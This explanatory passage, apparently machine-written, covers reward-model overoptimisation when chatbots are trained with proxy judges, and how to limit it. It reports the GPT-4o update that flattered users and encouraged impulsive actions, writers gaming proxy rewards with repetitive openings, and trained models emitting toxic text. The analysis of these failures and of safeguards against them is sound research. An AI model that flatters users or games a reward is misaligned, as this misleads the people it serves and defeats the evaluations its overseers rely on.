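| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

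So a judge that is wrong on almost a third of pairs can still improve a writer a good deal. This fits the best-of-64 example, where half of the winning score is error but the chosen story is much better than average. The human comparison tested only the finished writer, so we can't tell from it whether more training would have made the stories worse. Li and colleagues also don't report whether the stories became more alike.

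Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, relied more directly on human ratings. They collected more than 200,000 responses to creativity tests and turned some of the English ones into 42,058 pairs, each with a higher-rated and a lower-rated response. Their method trains a model to make the higher-rated response more likely, and gives each pair a weight:

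weight = diversity + novelty + surprise + quality of the higher-rated response

Diversity is the response's average semantic distance from other highly rated responses to the same prompt. Novelty measures how far apart in meaning the words within a response are, relative to what is usual for that prompt. Surprise is high when another language model predicts the text poorly. A reward model estimates quality. Researchers can drop any of the four terms or change its weight.

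This method uses human preferences over a fixed set of training pairs. The model therefore has less opportunity to drift towards texts that a proxy overrates than in Raychev's experiment, where the judge assessed new stories at every step.

Fifteen people compared the trained models' responses with those of other models, without knowing that any of the texts were machine-written. The models had to finish a sentence such as "At a sleepover we ..." creatively. The version trained for novelty, diversity and surprise beat all four of the other models, including GPT-4o. Adding the quality term made the results slightly worse.

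The test was small, covering one task and four prompts. Its 320 comparisons come to about 16 for each pairing of models if they were evenly spread. The researchers used an automatic score to choose each model's four best responses out of 16, so the result doesn't describe typical responses. They also noticed that the trained models were more likely to produce unsafe or toxic text, even when nobody asked for it. None of the four terms in the weight penalises such text.

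### ChatGPT's users and essay writers

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

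The ratings came from real people, so a more accurate model of those ratings wouldn't have solved the problem. Users can like an agreeable answer when they read it and be worse off for following it. OpenAI wrote in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Gao and colleagues had pointed out that their design leaves out this gap between what people choose and what they want, because it treats the gold model's choices as correct by definition.

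Before the release, most of OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users had responded well. Its trials usually measure thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences and how much they use the model. A trial that relies on the same kind of feedback as the training is a weak check, since flattery raises the scores in both. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each release and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

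People can optimise a score as well. In 2001, the testing organisation ETS published *Stumping E-Rater*, for which Donald Powers and colleagues invited writing experts to fool E-rater, its automatic essay marker. The experts received a detailed explanation of how it worked and wrote essays meant to score too high or too low, which two trained readers also marked. The experts were better at getting undeserved high marks than undeserved low ones. E-rater was far simpler than a modern language model, but any marker faces a similar risk once candidates or their tutors know what it rewards. A marker's agreement with examiners on essays written in good faith is weak evidence of how well it would handle essays written to fool it.

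### Limiting drift

The most common safeguard is to subtract a penalty for drift from the reward:

reward = predicted score − weight × drift

Penalising drift during training keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, where the reward model's scores are more reliable. The evidence that this helps is mixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did not improve the gold score at a given amount of drift, so its effect was much like stopping the training early. They warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

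Too strict a limit on drift can also prevent useful changes. Raychev and colleagues varied the strength of the limit by a factor of 50. In the part of the training for which they had drift figures, the writer with the strictest limit reached a gold rating of 357, while the one with the loosest reached 1,122. According to the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the right amount of drift to allow grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons the proxy learned from, so each doubling of the data would justify the same small amount of extra drift.

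A drift penalty gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose a chatbot produces one worthless text once in a million responses, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10,000. If training raises the text's frequency to one in a thousand, the average score rises by about 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. The drift is about 0.001 × ln 1,000 = 0.007, compared with 3.17 for picking the best of 64. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, a chatbot can reach any average score with as little drift as one likes and still be no more useful than before. They suggest using rewards with an upper limit or light tails.

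### Fresh ratings and new training data

A more direct safeguard is to have people compare the chatbot's current responses with earlier ones, and to stop training when they start to prefer the earlier ones. Large declines take few comparisons to detect. If people agreed with the gold judge about the writer that fell from 803 to 501, they would prefer its earlier stories 85% of the time, and 20 comparisons would usually be enough to show the decline. After a fall of 60 points, the average for writers trained by verdict-only judges in Raychev's experiment, they would prefer the earlier stories only 58.5% of the time. It would take about 130 comparisons to reduce the margin of error to 8.5 percentage points, the difference between that rate and an even split.

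Choosing the best of many saved versions by their human ratings also inflates the winner's rating, because part of its lead will come from luck. A company that wants to know how good the chosen version is should collect new ratings for it. The peak ratings in Raychev's experiment have the same problem, because the gold judge's ratings were used both to pick the best version and to score it.

People's ratings of new responses can also serve to retrain the reward model. If the chatbot has started to open every story with a dream, the new training data will contain many such stories with low ratings, and the reward model can learn that dreams don't deserve extra credit. In the shelf-life study of mathematics judges, training on newer models' answers made judges more accurate on those answers. Gao and colleagues calculated what repeated retraining might achieve in reinforcement learning. If the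 training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score should increase by

β × d × ln k

Four rounds would add 1.39 × β × d, and sixteen would add twice as much. The researchers didn't test this calculation, which assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that distances add up from round to round. Retraining also wouldn't remove the ordinary random error in the best-of-64 example, which affects every new reward model too.

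*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) recommends using several reward models at once, which can reduce some of that error. A story that one model overrates by accident is less likely to get a high score from all of them. The method doesn't help with preferences that all the models learned from the same raters.

### Checking for repetition

These measures might all have missed the repeated opening line, though someone who read twenty stories in a row would notice it immediately. People who compare two stories at a time could keep preferring the one with a striking first sentence, and fresh ratings would then suggest that the writer was improving.

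A program can make the same check by counting how many different opening lines appear in a few hundred stories, or by grouping responses that express the same idea, as MuseScorer does. It should check each saved version of the chatbot, because the chatbot can become repetitive while its rating is still rising.

Developers can also reward variety during training. In Ismayilzada and colleagues' tests, the model trained with the diversity term alone scored highest on diversity, without a large loss of quality. However, the researchers used the same formula for training and testing, and responses that make no sense can easily increase variety. A chatbot trained to vary its opening lines might also tell the same story after each one, so testing needs a measure of variety that was not used in training.
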